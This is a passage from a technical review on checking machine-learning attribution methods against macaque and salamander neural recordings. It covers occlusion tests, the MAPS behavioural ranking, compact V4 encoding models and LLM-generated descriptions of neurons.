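2. **Name the question.** For example, how much does the spike count from 60 to 160 milliseconds after image onset fall when grey replaces this region?
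3. **Compute the maps.** Run every attribution method on the same model and the same photographs, and add up the scores within each square of a 4-by-4 grid.
4. **Predict the effects.** For each single square and for some pairs of squares, use the scores to predict the drop in response.
5. **Measure the effects.** Show the masked photographs to both the model and the monkey.
6. **Score the two errors separately.**

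For the last step, let $A_S$ be the drop that a heatmap predicts for masking the set of squares $S$, $M_S$ the drop in the model and $N_S$ the drop in the neuron. Over $K$ masks,

$$E_{\text{method}}=\frac1K\sum_S(A_S-M_S)^2,\qquad E_{\text{model}}=\frac1K\sum_S(M_S-N_S)^2.$$

The first error measures how faithful the heatmap is to the model, and the second measures how well the model predicts the neuron. Comparing the heatmap directly with the neuron could hide both. Suppose a heatmap predicts that the response will drop by 20 spikes per second when an eye is covered and by 0 when a mouth is covered. The model's response drops by 10 in both cases, while the neuron's drops by 20 and 0. Both mean squared errors are 100, but the heatmap matches the neuron perfectly because the errors cancel. This match shouldn't count as evidence for the method, which would probably fail on the next cell.

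Some methods, such as Grad-CAM, produce scores that are not in units of spikes. To compare methods fairly, the tester could multiply each method's scores by one positive constant, fitted on other photographs. Occlusion with the same grey squares would have no method error on single squares by definition, so the test needs a separate score for pairs of squares. Pairs would also show interactions, such as the one between a face and a body.

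Soft-edged masks are preferable because hard edges can excite visual cells. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) used a soft-edged window for this reason when applying occlusion to a network aligned with V1 activity. The data for fitting the model should include other photographs with similar masks, or the model's predictions for masked images will be extrapolations. Repeating some tests with the masked area filled by a piece of another photograph instead of grey would show whether the results depend on the filler.

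Noise would limit the size of effect that the test can detect. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single spike count, $n_0$ the number of repeats of the intact photograph and $n_m$ the number for each masked version, the variance of a measured drop is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_m}\right).$$

With 80 intact repeats, 20 masked ones and a variance of 5, the standard error of the drop is 0.56 spikes. A drop of half a spike would be indistinguishable from noise, while a drop of two spikes would be clear. The expected noise variance should also be subtracted from $E_{\text{model}}$, because otherwise the cell's variability would be counted as model error.

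Ten photographs, each with 16 single-square masks and 16 pairs, would need 7,200 presentations. Willeke and colleagues used about 9,000 to fit their models, which would bring the total to about 16,200. Karantzas and colleagues could record about 20,000 in a day, so there would be some room for the synthetic images. But each set of photographs would suit only one neuron, so 50 neurons could take up to 50 recording days.

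The test would also need simple baselines, such as the edge detector that beat many methods on planted stickers and the heatmap for a neighbouring neuron with a similar receptive field but different preferences. If a neuron's own heatmap predicts the effects of masking no better than its neighbour's does, the method has probably found only the location of the neuron's receptive field.

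## Attribution methods ranked by behaviour and IT recordings

Testing heatmaps against masked photographs one neuron at a time would take weeks of recording. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) tried a quicker approach, computing heatmaps on ordinary image classifiers and ranking the attribution methods by the behaviour of other networks and then of people and monkeys. They also used recordings from IT, but did not compute a heatmap for any cell.

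In the behavioural task, a photograph appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for another 100, and the viewer then picks which of two objects it contained. The objects are of ten kinds, including bears, cars and chairs. For each photograph, the team averaged accuracy over the nine possible wrong options. The list of accuracies shows which photographs a viewer finds hard, and two viewers with the same overall score can have quite different lists.

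### How much the methods disagree

The team used 11 networks, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and 12 attribution methods. To measure disagreement, they rescaled each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then took the distance between pairs of maps. For two maps $a$ and $b$ with $P$ values each and a correlation of $r$,

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2P(1-r),$$

so this distance depends only on how well the maps correlate. Maps from different methods on one network were much further apart than maps from one method on separately trained copies of the network ($p<0.001$).

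The comparison probably understates the effect of training, because the copies kept the same downloaded weights in every layer but the last. Architecture may matter more. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites work on chest X-rays in which heatmaps reproduced poorly from one architecture to another.

Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that also found large disagreements. It compared six methods on four benchmarks, and the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. Before calling such a disagreement a real conflict, they recommend checking whether both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, whether they use the same baseline and treat missing inputs alike, and how large each method's approximation error is. Few comparisons would pass these checks. For example,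 a gradient map and an occlusion map can have a low correlation just because one is fine-grained and the other is coarse.

Attribution methods that work in similar ways agree more closely. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared RISE with HSIC, which also perturbs the image, and found that the peaks of the HSIC maps consistently fell in high-scoring regions of the RISE maps.

### Turning heatmaps into masked images

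MAPS starts from the problem that nobody can compute a gradient through a monkey's brain. Muzellec and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that needs only behaviour, and they first tested it on pairs of networks, where they could also compare the maps directly:

1. For each network (the target), find the network whose image-by-image accuracies correlate best with its own (the reference). For ResNet50 this was VGG19, with a correlation of 0.74.
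2. For each attribution method, compute maps on both networks and score their similarity as $1/(\lVert A_{\text{ref}}-A_{\text{target}}\rVert+10^{-8})$, averaged over images. The team calls the resulting order of the methods the ground truth.
3. Take the absolute values of the reference's map, keep the pixels with the highest scores, and replace the rest with grey. The share of pixels kept ranges from 1% to 50%.
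4. Show these masked images to both networks and correlate their image-by-image accuracies.
5. Check whether the methods with the most similar maps in step 2 also give the highest correlations in step 4.

For most networks the two rankings matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 for ResNet50. This figure is somewhat inflated because the team reported the best result from 12 pixel budgets. With 12 methods, chance rank correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.30, and the highest of 12 independent ones would average about 0.49. Neighbouring budgets give similar images, so their results are not independent, and the true chance level is below 0.49 but still above zero.

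The team then ranked the methods by the correlation in step 4, averaged over all pairs of networks. Noise-tunnel saliency, another name for SmoothGrad, came first with 0.73. Deconvolution, which resembles guided backpropagation but does not depend on whether each ReLU was active, came last with 0.66. The other ten methods fall in between, about 0.006 apart on average, so their order could easily change with different photographs. Occlusion came eighth, although it was the only method that consistently beat an edge detector on planted stickers.

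### Agreement between two networks' maps

The "ground truth" in step 2 measures whether two networks' maps resemble each other, which they can do without either being right. For example, an edge detector ignores the network, so it produces the same map for both members of a pair and would get a similarity score of $1/10^{-8}$, or 100 million, the highest the formula allows.

Real attribution methods can come close to this. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. The first network relied on the watermark. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy (0.5 is chance and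 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

Five attribution methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark to a similar degree for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variance in the importance the methods gave that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge filter. Three of the five methods, deconvolution, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, are also in the MAPS ranking.

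Some of this highlighting may be faithful, because watermarks slightly affected the output of the networks that had never seen one in training. Those networks scored 0.90 on clean test images and 0.87 when half of the images had a watermark. But the result also suggests that two networks' maps might agree because both follow the strong edges in the photograph.

Step 4 has a related weakness. Both networks see the same masked images, and some will be harder than others for any network, for instance because the mask removes most of the object. The two lists of accuracies would therefore correlate even if the masks were arbitrary. Muzellec and colleagues report no result for masks made at random, from edges or from another photograph's heatmap, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.73 comes from the heatmaps.

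### People and the Bubbles method

For the human test, the team set aside 40 photographs and used ConvNeXt, the network whose accuracies best matched people's. They made masked images using only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked methods and showed the images to 56 people.

The benchmark was Bubbles, a method that Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced to study human recognition and Touryan and Mazer later used on V4 neurons. Each of 40 photographs appeared behind 50 different masks with random holes, and the helpful regions were identified from the masks that people did best with. This took about 36,000 trials. People were then tested on the selected regions alone in about 10,000 more trials.

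Muzellec and colleagues judge a mask by how accurate people remain on the masked images and by consistency, which is how well those accuracies correlate with accuracies on the full photographs. Showing the whole object without its background kept accuracy at 0.93, but consistency was only 0.38, presumably because the background is part of what makes some photographs hard. At one setting, Bubbles gave an accuracy of 0.83 and a consistency of 0.56.

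With noise-tunnel saliency, people were 84% correct when they could see only 5% of the pixels. They were more accurate than with Bubbles at every pixel budget compared ($p=0.016$, the smallest value possible with six pairs in this one-sided test). The advantage in consistency was less certain ($p=0.07$). Consistency fell as low as 0.40, about the same as for the cut-out objects, which the team treats as an example of a bad explanation.

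Accuracy and consistency both fell faster with deconvolution than with noise-tunnel saliency. This is the best biological evidence in the study that one method's maps are more useful than another's, because people saw the masked images themselves. However, the difference could also come from the shape of the regions each method leaves visible. If deconvolution leaves scattered specks and noise-tunnel saliency leaves connected patches, people will find the specks harder to recognise wherever they are in the image.

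Bubbles is also an imperfect reference. In *Troubles with bubbles*, Murray and Gold (2004) worked out what it recovers for a simple observer who multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If $T$ is the list of weights, $I_X$ and $I_Y$ are the two pictures to be told apart, and $b$ is the shape of one hole, the expected Bubbles map is

$$\mathbb{E}[B]=u+v\;b*b*\bigl(T\circ(I_X-I_Y)\bigr),$$

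where $u$ and $v$ are constants, $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $*$ blurs. The map is therefore blurred twice, and it leaves out any pixel that the observer weighs but that is the same in both pictures.

Their second, more serious objection is that hiding parts of an image can change which features people use. Someone who normally recognises a bear by its head might use the legs when a mask hides the head. The Bubbles map would then show both, although the person uses only the head in the full photograph. Murray and Gold tested people on illusory squares and found that showing isolated fragments can drastically change how they do a task. A heatmap that matches a Bubbles map may therefore match how people cope with fragments instead of how they see whole pictures.

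### Monkeys and IT neurons that saw only full photographs

Two monkeys did the same task on full photographs while the team recorded multi-unit activity in IT from 70 to 170 milliseconds after image onset. Of the networks, a ResNet50 trained without labels matched the monkeys best. The table lists these tests alongside the human ones.

| Saw the masked images | Compared with | Noise-tunnel saliency against deconvolution |
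|---|---|---|
| People | People's accuracy on full photographs | Consistency falls more slowly |
| ConvNeXt | People's accuracy on full photographs | $t(5)=1.888$, reported $p=0.009$ |
| ResNet50 | Monkeys' accuracy on full photographs | $t(5)=2.79$, $p=0.019$ |
| ResNet50 | IT responses to full photographs | $t(5)=2.91$, $p=0.017$ |

The second row contains an error, since $t(5)=1.888$ corresponds to a one-sided $p$ of about 0.06. For the last row, the paper's main text describes decoders that predict the object's identity from IT activity, but its methods section describes a ridge regression for each neuron, which is closer to an encoding model.

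All three $t$-tests compare the two methods at six pixel budgets. The six pairs come from the same photographs and the same people or monkeys, so they are far from independent. The $p$-values suggest that the difference holds across budgets, but they are little evidence that it would hold in other monkeys or with other photographs.

A bigger problem is that the monkeys never saw masked images, either in the behavioural tests or during the IT recordings. Suppose, as an invented example, that monkeys recognise zebras by the head and a network recognises them by the stripes. On three photographs in which the zebra gets smaller, the monkeys are 95%, 85% and 70% correct. The network, shown only the stripes that its heatmap highlights, is 96%, 86% and 72% correct. Both sets of scores fall in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1 and the heatmap appears to have captured the monkeys' strategy,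 even though the monkeys might have been guessing if they had seen only the stripes.

If the mask hid nothing, the score would be the correlation between the network and the monkeys on full photographs. The mask can change only how much of the network's own behaviour is preserved, so the monkey and IT tests mostly measure whether a heatmap keeps the pixels that the network needs. They are a reasonable test of faithfulness to the network, but they provide little evidence about which pixels matter to the monkey.

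An older experiment shows that the worry is realistic. Nielsen, Logothetis and Rainer (2006), in *Discrimination Strategies of Humans and Rhesus Monkeys for Complex Visual Displays*, trained two monkeys to tell natural scenes apart, then used Bubbles to find which regions each one relied on. The monkeys were 95% and 98% correct on full images, yet one used detailed regions near the centre and the other used plainer regions near the border. The two monkeys' regions overlapped by only 17%. The regions people used covered 77% of the first monkey's regions and 19% of the second's.

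Nielsen and colleagues conclude that performance on the full images could not have revealed this difference. MAPS compares accuracy photograph by photograph, which provides more information, but it also pools the two monkeys. Nielsen and colleagues then checked their maps in the animals, which the macaque part of MAPS does not do. The monkeys still performed above chance with only the 10% most diagnostic pixels, and fell to chance with the 50% least diagnostic ones.

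### Rival rankings

An earlier ranking, by Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, put a different method first. They collected six measures of which parts of 25 photographs matter to people, including eye movements and ratings of small patches. They then took what these measures had in common and compared it with heatmaps from a range of networks. Methods based on guided backpropagation had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human maps, while Grad-CAM and its relatives averaged 0.27. The highest correlation was 0.71, for guided backpropagation combined with SmoothGrad on AlexNet.

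Langlois and colleagues also showed people masked pictures, but added a control that MAPS lacks by making some masks from a different picture's heatmap. People recognised pictures better when the mask came from the same picture's heatmap, and the choice of attribution method made a larger difference with these masks than with the control masks.

Guided backpropagation ranked only fifth in MAPS. It matched Langlois and colleagues' human maps well, but its heatmaps hardly change when the network's weights are random. People tend to look at places with strong structure, and these heatmaps tend to highlight such places too. A method can therefore resemble human vision while revealing little about the network it is supposed to explain, so similarity to people is a poor test of faithfulness.

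Noise-tunnel saliency also came first in *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks* (Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar, 2024), an earlier version of the project with ten methods and about 300 people. This gives its top place some support, though the best network in that version was VGG-16, with a correlation of 0.45. No independent replication appears to have been published. A newer ranking, *Learn to Rank* (2026), scores methods by how masking affects a classifier and uses no data from people or monkeys.

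### Behaviour as a criterion, and the missing experiments

Muzellec and colleagues prefer behavioural tests to judging heatmaps by eye because the tests can prove a heatmap wrong and can use the same masked images for a network, a person or a monkey. The tests also need far fewer human trials than Bubbles. Once the network and attribution method are chosen, new masks require no further human trials, and about 4,000 trials on the full photographs were enough for comparison.

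These are good reasons to use masked images, and equally good reasons to show them to the monkeys. The team suggests making masks from different layers of a network to see which best predicts how neural responses degrade under masking. They also propose silencing the parts of cortex that correspond to the features highlighted in a heatmap, by inactivation or with light, and checking whether recognition worsens as predicted. They cite *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) as work in this direction.

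Silencing a group of neurons would test whether they matter for recognising bears, for example. It could not show which pixels drove them, because it affects their responses to every part of the picture. Finding those pixels would require recording from the neurons while the monkeys view the masked photographs, much as Nielsen and colleagues recorded from IT while monkeys viewed objects with parts covered.

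## Encoding models small enough to take apart

An experiment with masked photographs already exists for V4. It came out of a project with a different aim, in which Cowley, Stan and colleagues wanted encoding models small enough for a person to read (*Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, preprint 2023, revised version in *Nature*, February 2026). Most encoding models have millions of weights, so a researcher can measure everything such a model does and still not know how it does it. A method that scores the model's inner steps then has no known answer to be checked against. A model with a few hundred filters might provide one.

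### Compressing a model of V4

The team recorded from electrode arrays in three monkeys and trained on 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images. Some of the neurons were probably multi-unit sites. For some sessions they chose images adaptively, by training a group of networks on all earlier recordings, running 500,000 photographs through them, and picking those for which the networks' predictions differed most. They also made "gaudy" images by setting every colour value in a photograph to its minimum or maximum. Training on these two kinds of image gave better predictions for ordinary photographs than training on the same number of random photographs.

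The large model passes an image through part of ResNet50, whose weights stay fixed, and then through 25 small networks whose predictions it averages. Cowley and colleagues compressed it in two steps, distillation and pruning. For distillation, they trained a five-layer network to reproduce the large model's predictions of one neuron's responses to 12 million photographs. The same small network explained only 11% of the variance when trained directly on the recordings, which contain too few images. For pruning, they removed filters whose activity hardly varied across photographs and retrained what was left.

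| Model | Parameters (approximate) | Median share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout on ResNet50 | 6 million | 0.45 |
| Large model | 60 million | 0.60 |
| Compact model, one per neuron | 12,000 | 0.55 |

The median compact model has 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the large model. These scores come from the preprint, which uses a stricter noise correction than many earlier papers. An older correction added about 0.15 to the ResNet50 score. Even a complete account of a compact model covers only a little over half of what an image contributes to the neuron's response.

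Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, had already used compressed networks because models with hundreds of filters were hard to interpret. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that networks with four convolutional layers predict mouse visual cortex at least as well as much deeper ones. Models of macaque V1 and IT can also be strongly compressed, according to the *Nature* abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*.

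The compact models keep roughly 50 filters in each of the first three layers and only 5 to 10 in each of the last two, a narrowing that Cowley and colleagues call the consolidation step. Filters in the early layers are similar across the neurons' models, while the later layers differ. When the team forced all 219 neurons to share their first three layers, 10 filters per layer were enough to beat the ResNet50 readout, and accuracy levelled off at around 50. They conclude that V4 neurons share a set of simple features and specialise in how they combine them. Some of the similarity may instead arise because every compact model learned from the same large model.

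### A dot detector from input to output

Cowley and colleagues took one compact model apart, choosing it because its preferred images were full of dots. It responds most to about three small dots to the right of the image's centre, yet none of its early filters looks like a dot. To find where the preference for dot size arises, they switched off filters and computed

$$\mathrm{DSI}=\frac{\sum_x\bigl(\tilde r_{\text{off}}(x)-\tilde r_{\text{on}}(x)\bigr)^2}{\sum_x\tilde r_{\text{on}}(x)^2},$$

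where $\tilde r_{\text{on}}(x)$ and $\tilde r_{\text{off}}(x)$ are the model's responses to a dot of size $x$ with the filter on and off, each with its mean over all sizes subtracted. A value of 0 means that switching off the filter changed nothing. If the response no longer depends on size, the value is 1. (It would also be 1 if the preference doubled in strength, so one has to look at the tuning curve as well.)

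One filter in layer 4 scored close to 1, and its curve was flat. No single filter in layer 3 had such an effect. The team then switched off layer 3 filters cumulatively, starting with the least important, and could remove about 40 of the 54 before the preference for size weakened much. Among the last 12 they found six that carry out a simple computation:

1. The first two layers turn the image into maps of local features.
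2. Four excitatory filters in layer 3 each respond to one of the dot's four rounded corners, and two inhibitory filters respond to large edges.
3. The model adds the six resulting maps position by position and sets negative sums to zero.
4. The layer 4 filter processes the result, and a strong total signals a dot.

To see why dot size matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four corner filters contributes 1 at one position and inhibition subtracts 1.5 at every position. For a small dot, the four contributions add up at the same position, giving 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. For a large dot, they fall at four different positions, each giving 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. In the actual model, inhibition is also weaker for small dots, which widens the difference. A tiny dot produces too little excitation to cause a response.

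The preference for several dots arises later. Layer 5 spreads excitation around the region that contains the dots and subtracts a smaller region inside it, so only an outline remains. The readout responds if this outline falls within a fixed area. With one dot, excitation and inhibition largely cancel, and with many dots the outline lies outside the area.

The other six of the last 12 filters seemed redundant or weaker, so the diagram simplifies even this small model. Switching filters off can show how much the diagram leaves out.

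### Predictions tested in the monkeys

Cowley and colleagues tested five dot-selective models with dot images, but not the dissected model, because its neuron belonged to a different monkey. The matching V4 neurons preferred particular dot sizes, positions and numbers. Synthetic images from the models drove four of the five neurons more strongly than random photographs did. So V4 contains dot-selective cells, but nobody has shown that any of them combines four corner signals and subtracts large edges. The team suggests testing such predictions by tracing the connections between cells or by disturbing the circuit.

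They tested the compact models' preferred images more widely, on 78 neurons in two monkeys. Out of 500,000 photographs, the one each model predicted would raise firing most raised it by 137% on average over random photographs, and the model's synthetic image raised it by 153%. The models had predicted that the synthetic images would beat the photographs by about 112 spikes per second, but the neurons showed no significant difference. Willeke and colleagues' synthetic images had outperformed the best of only 5,000 photographs, so part of their advantage may have come from searching too few photographs. Small changes to ordinary photographs, averaging 4% of the intensity range, raised firing by 84% or lowered it by 33%, as intended.

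The masking experiment used blur instead of grey. The team blurred each neuron's preferred photograph one small patch at a time and recorded how the model's prediction changed, which is occlusion with a different filler. They then showed a monkey the photograph with each of 25 patches blurred in turn. In the published examples, the neurons' maps largely match the models'. In a stricter test, they blurred a set of patches for which the model predicted the largest drop in response. Firing fell by 46%, compared with 4% when they blurred random areas of the same total size.

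This is good evidence that compact models locate the parts of a photograph that drive a V4 neuron. It doesn't compare attribution methods, because the team made every map by blurring. Someone could compare them by computing gradient maps, Shapley values and other attributions on the same models and checking the results against the same recordings.

### Circuits recovered from a model of the retina

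None of these tests examines the circuit inside V4. Physiologists know much more about the circuitry of the retina, where an attribution method has already been compared with biology. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) analyses a three-layer network that predicts the firing of salamander ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had trained the network on natural movies, and they returned to the retinal code for natural scenes in a 2023 paper in *Neuron*. The network also reproduces responses to several artificial stimuli that were not in its training data.

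Tanaka and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the network's hidden units instead of its pixels. If $s$ is the stimulus, $w_j$ the filter of unit $j$ and $z_j$ the unit's activation before its nonlinearity, the unit's score is

$$A_j=(w_j\cdot s)\int_0^1\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{\alpha s}d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to the predicted response $r$. The first layer has 10,368 units of eight types, each type repeated across the image. When the whole screen flashes, all units of a type receive the same input, so the team could add up the scores within each type and compare the eight totals. They then built a reduced circuit from the types with large scores. In the table, ON and OFF are the standard names for the retinal pathways that signal brightening and darkening, respectively.

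| Response of the retina | Reduced circuit | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes come earlier when the light dims more | Fast OFF excitation, cut short by slower ON inhibition | The same theory existed, and drug experiments show that both pathways are necessary |
| A burst follows when a moving bar reverses | Excitation from one type, with inhibition from another that fixes the delay | Agrees in outline with a model built from experiments |
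| Activity runs ahead of a moving bar | Inhibition trims the trailing edge | Agrees in outline with earlier models |
| A burst follows when one flash in a regular series is missing | One OFF and two ON pathways | New hypothesis |

The first row is the most convincing because the drug experiments are independent of any model. The next two rows compare one model with another, and only qualitatively. The researchers also knew the earlier theories when they decided which units to keep. Still, all three matches would be surprising if either the network or the attribution method were badly wrong about the retina. The study tried no other attribution method, so it can't show whether gradient times input, for example, would have found the same circuits.

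### A model written as a program

Compression starts from an opaque model and makes it smaller. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a model that was readable from the start. The agent wrote a program that turns an image into features, checked how well those features predicted human fMRI responses, revised the program and repeated this for 600 rounds. It was not allowed to train the features, and only the final ridge regression used the brain data directly.

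The final program has 865 lines and computes 9,996 features in 14 named ways. It begins with filters like those in standard models of V1 and adds measures such as colour contrast, how sharply contours bend and whether shading suggests a pit or a ridge. Mehta and colleagues then tested it on four people from a different dataset. In early visual areas, its average correlation was 0.443, about the same as AlexNet's and higher than the 0.400 of the best of seven older interpretable models. In the higher areas that process objects, it reached 0.317, compared with 0.256 for the best older model, 0.283 for all seven combined and 0.391 for AlexNet. The program therefore falls well short of a trained network in the areas where attribution would be most useful.

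Readable code can expose mistakes. In a parallel experiment with people listening to stories, a single revision raised the correlation from 0.067 to 0.104. The new features encoded only a word's position in the story, and they had picked up a signal at the start and end of each scan that was unrelated to language.

However, reading a program is not enough to determine which of its parts explains a response. Mehta and colleagues split each voxel's correlation among the 14 computations, and one measure of shading received 38% of the credit in V1. When they removed that measure and refitted the regression, the model lost only 1.5% of its explained variance. Both figures are correct, because the fitted model relied on the shading measure but the other features made up for it after refitting. Depending on the area, 88% to 96% of the explained variance was not unique to any one computation. The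 program was also hard to condense. Four versions rebuilt from a 185-word summary scored 0.451 on average, against 0.488 for the original. After the team removed what a standard V1 model predicts, the four versions' predictions resembled one another more than they resembled the original's.

### Different mechanisms behind the same responses

The doubt about compact models is that they may keep the responses and change the mechanism. Distillation rewards the small network only for matching the large one's output. For example, two networks can exactly compute $r=\max(a,b)$, the response of the earlier neuron driven by a curve or a red patch:

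$$r=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.9$, both networks output 0.9, but the hidden unit's value is 0.6 in the first and 0 in the second. No recording of the neuron's responses could favour one network over the other, so an experimenter who looked for a cell that signals "more red than curve" would be relying on an arbitrary choice between them.

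Fitted models do differ internally. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on the same recordings from V1 of freely moving mice, changing only the part that processes the image. Two of the models predicted responses almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The team then trained a simple classifier to read the orientation of a grating from each model's hidden features. It was right 78% of the time for the first model and 61% for the second, where chance was 12.5%. Across all eight models, however, better response prediction tended to accompany more accurate orientation decoding. Such a classifier shows what information a layer contains, which may not be what the model uses, so the result is stronger evidence that the models' representations differ than that their mechanisms do.

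Cowley and colleagues' controls show that the small model is not unique. When they pruned from the first layer to the last instead of the reverse, the median model kept 264 filters instead of 164. The models still narrowed after layer 3, so that finding is safer than any particular set of six filters. Distilling the dot detector several times from different random starts would test whether the four corner filters recur. Even if they did, they might reflect the easiest way for a small convolutional network to detect dots, and V4 could use another.

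This doubt matters less for testing attribution methods, because anyone with the model can confirm how the dot detector itself works by switching filters off. A method that scores hidden units should recover that mechanism. The large dot would be a hard case. With the invented numbers from earlier, removing the inhibition would raise the total from 0 to 4. Yet both the plain gradient and integrated gradients from a blank would give the inhibitory filters a score of zero, because inhibition keeps every sum below zero along the path. The same thing happened in the "conflict" network of *XAI-Units*, but here the model learned the cancellation from V4 recordings.

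## Descriptions of neurons in words, tested on the encoding model

A sentence such as "responds to small dark dots" describes a neuron much more briefly than a model with 164 filters. Machine-learning researchers already use software to write such sentences for units in artificial networks. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) did the same for models of macaque V1 and V4 neurons in *Letting the neural code speak*. Their study is the clearest case so far of a machine-learning interpretability method applied to macaque encoding models.

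### Writing and testing a description

The team used encoding models of the kind that Karantzas and colleagues built, for 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons with held-out correlations above 0.4. The procedure for each neuron had five steps:

1. Run 1.2 million photographs through the model, all scaled to the same contrast within the receptive field. Keep the 15 with the highest predicted responses. For non-sparse neurons (343 in V1 and 166 in V4), also keep the 15 with the lowest.
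2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, write a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Give Gemini the captions without the photographs, and have it write one paragraph on what they share. The paragraph covers the feature itself, what can vary without affecting the response, and the feature's size, position and colours.
4. Have Gemini turn the paragraph into 15 varied prompts, and have the image generator Imagen 4.0 draw them.
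5. Score the new pictures with the encoding model. For each picture, try rotations through a full circle, shifts of up to 1.5% of the image and size changes of up to 10%, and keep the version with the most extreme predicted response.

The method turns images into captions because current models are poor at comparing many images at once but good at comparing texts. To check the captions, the team had Imagen generate images from them, and these resembled the original photographs more than they resembled random ones. This is a lenient check, since a caption that mentions only a parrot would probably pass it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which describes features inside artificial vision models, compares its descriptions with human-written ones.

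One V4 neuron's highest-ranked photographs showed eye-like shapes surrounded by skin. The instructions are to use concrete visual terms, so a description should mention a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight and avoid the word "eye". The concrete description predicts more, because it implies that a wet pebble should also excite the neuron. Imagen's pictures showed round, glossy forms with highlights on organic backgrounds, and the encoding model predicted extreme responses to them. The pictures did not cover the full range of background colours that the neuron tolerates, so they were a better test of the feature than of what can vary around it.

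The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the pictures reached the most extreme 5% or 1% of predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs. The control applied the same rotations, shifts and size changes to random photographs.

| Area and aim | Extreme 5%, described | Extreme 5%, random | Extreme 1%, described | Extreme 1%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excite | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
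| V4, suppress | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, excite | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppress | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

The criterion is easier to meet than it may look, because about 60,000 of the photographs lie in the top 5%, while the description came from only the top 15. A high percentile also doesn't imply a high firing rate. If a sparse neuron barely responds to 97% of photographs, a picture at the 96th percentile barely excites it. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the top 5% is a weaker result than matching the original 15 photographs.

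It is also unclear whether the comparison with random photographs is fair. According to the published table's caption, a neuron counts as a success if its best generated picture passes. But even without any rotation, the best of 15 random photographs would reach the top 5% for about 54% of neurons ($1-0.95^{15}$), far more than the reported 8.8%. The team must therefore have used fewer random photographs or scored them differently, perhaps by their median. If they also scored the generated pictures by the median, the comparison is fair and the result is stronger than it appears from the caption.

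The descriptions worked least well for suppression in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that a V1 cell may have many unrelated kinds of suppressing image, which a one-paragraph description cannot cover. Consistent with this, Karantzas and colleagues found that the photographs that least excited their simulated complex cells had nothing obvious in common. Alternatively, language or the image generator may be too imprecise about angles and spatial frequencies.

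V1 also served as a known-answer test. The descriptions of V1 neurons mostly mention oriented edges, spatial frequency and whether the feature is lighter or darker than its surroundings, as a physiologist would expect, although the instructions contain no neuroscience. But step 5 rotates every picture through a full circle, so a description with the wrong preferred angle would score as well as one with the right angle. The team needed the rotation because Imagen can't reliably draw an edge at a given angle. A stricter test would compare the angle in each description with the preferred orientation recorded in the monkey.

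### Errors that the loop cannot detect

The encoding model selects the photographs in step 1 and scores the pictures in step 5. Suppose that a V4 neuron responds to fur and its model responds to eyes. Fur and eyes often appear together in photographs of animals, so the model could still predict the neuron fairly well. The 15 best photographs would show eyes, the description would mention a glossy dark sphere, Imagen would draw glossy dark spheres, and the model would give them high scores. The description would pass the test even though the neuron might not respond to a sphere without fur.

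The test is a valid check of whether a description is true of the model, because the pictures are new and the model could have responded weakly to them. It provides no new evidence about how well the model represents the neuron.

Overlap in training data may make agreement easier still. The photographs come from ImageNet, a large public collection, and the V4 backbone was trained on ImageNet too. Lad and colleagues say that the training data of Gemini and Imagen also overlap heavily with it. A feature common in ImageNet is therefore easy to caption, easy to draw and well represented in the encoding model, whether or not the neuron responds to it. The team points out that random photographs share these advantages and still score much lower. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information about the models, but it isn't evidence about the neurons.

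Running the same pictures through a second encoding model with a different backbone would take little compute and expose descriptions that depend on the quirks of one network. Lad and colleagues propose building models on backbones trained on separate image collections, and testing on scientific images and artworks. However, two models fitted to the same spikes could still make the same error, such as failing to distinguish eyes from fur.

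Only a recording session could show whether the descriptions hold for real neurons, and the team calls this an essential next step. For now, the team bases its confidence on experiments by Willeke and colleagues, in which synthetic images from similar models did excite V4 neurons. Those experiments did not include suppressing images, so the descriptions of suppressing features have less support.

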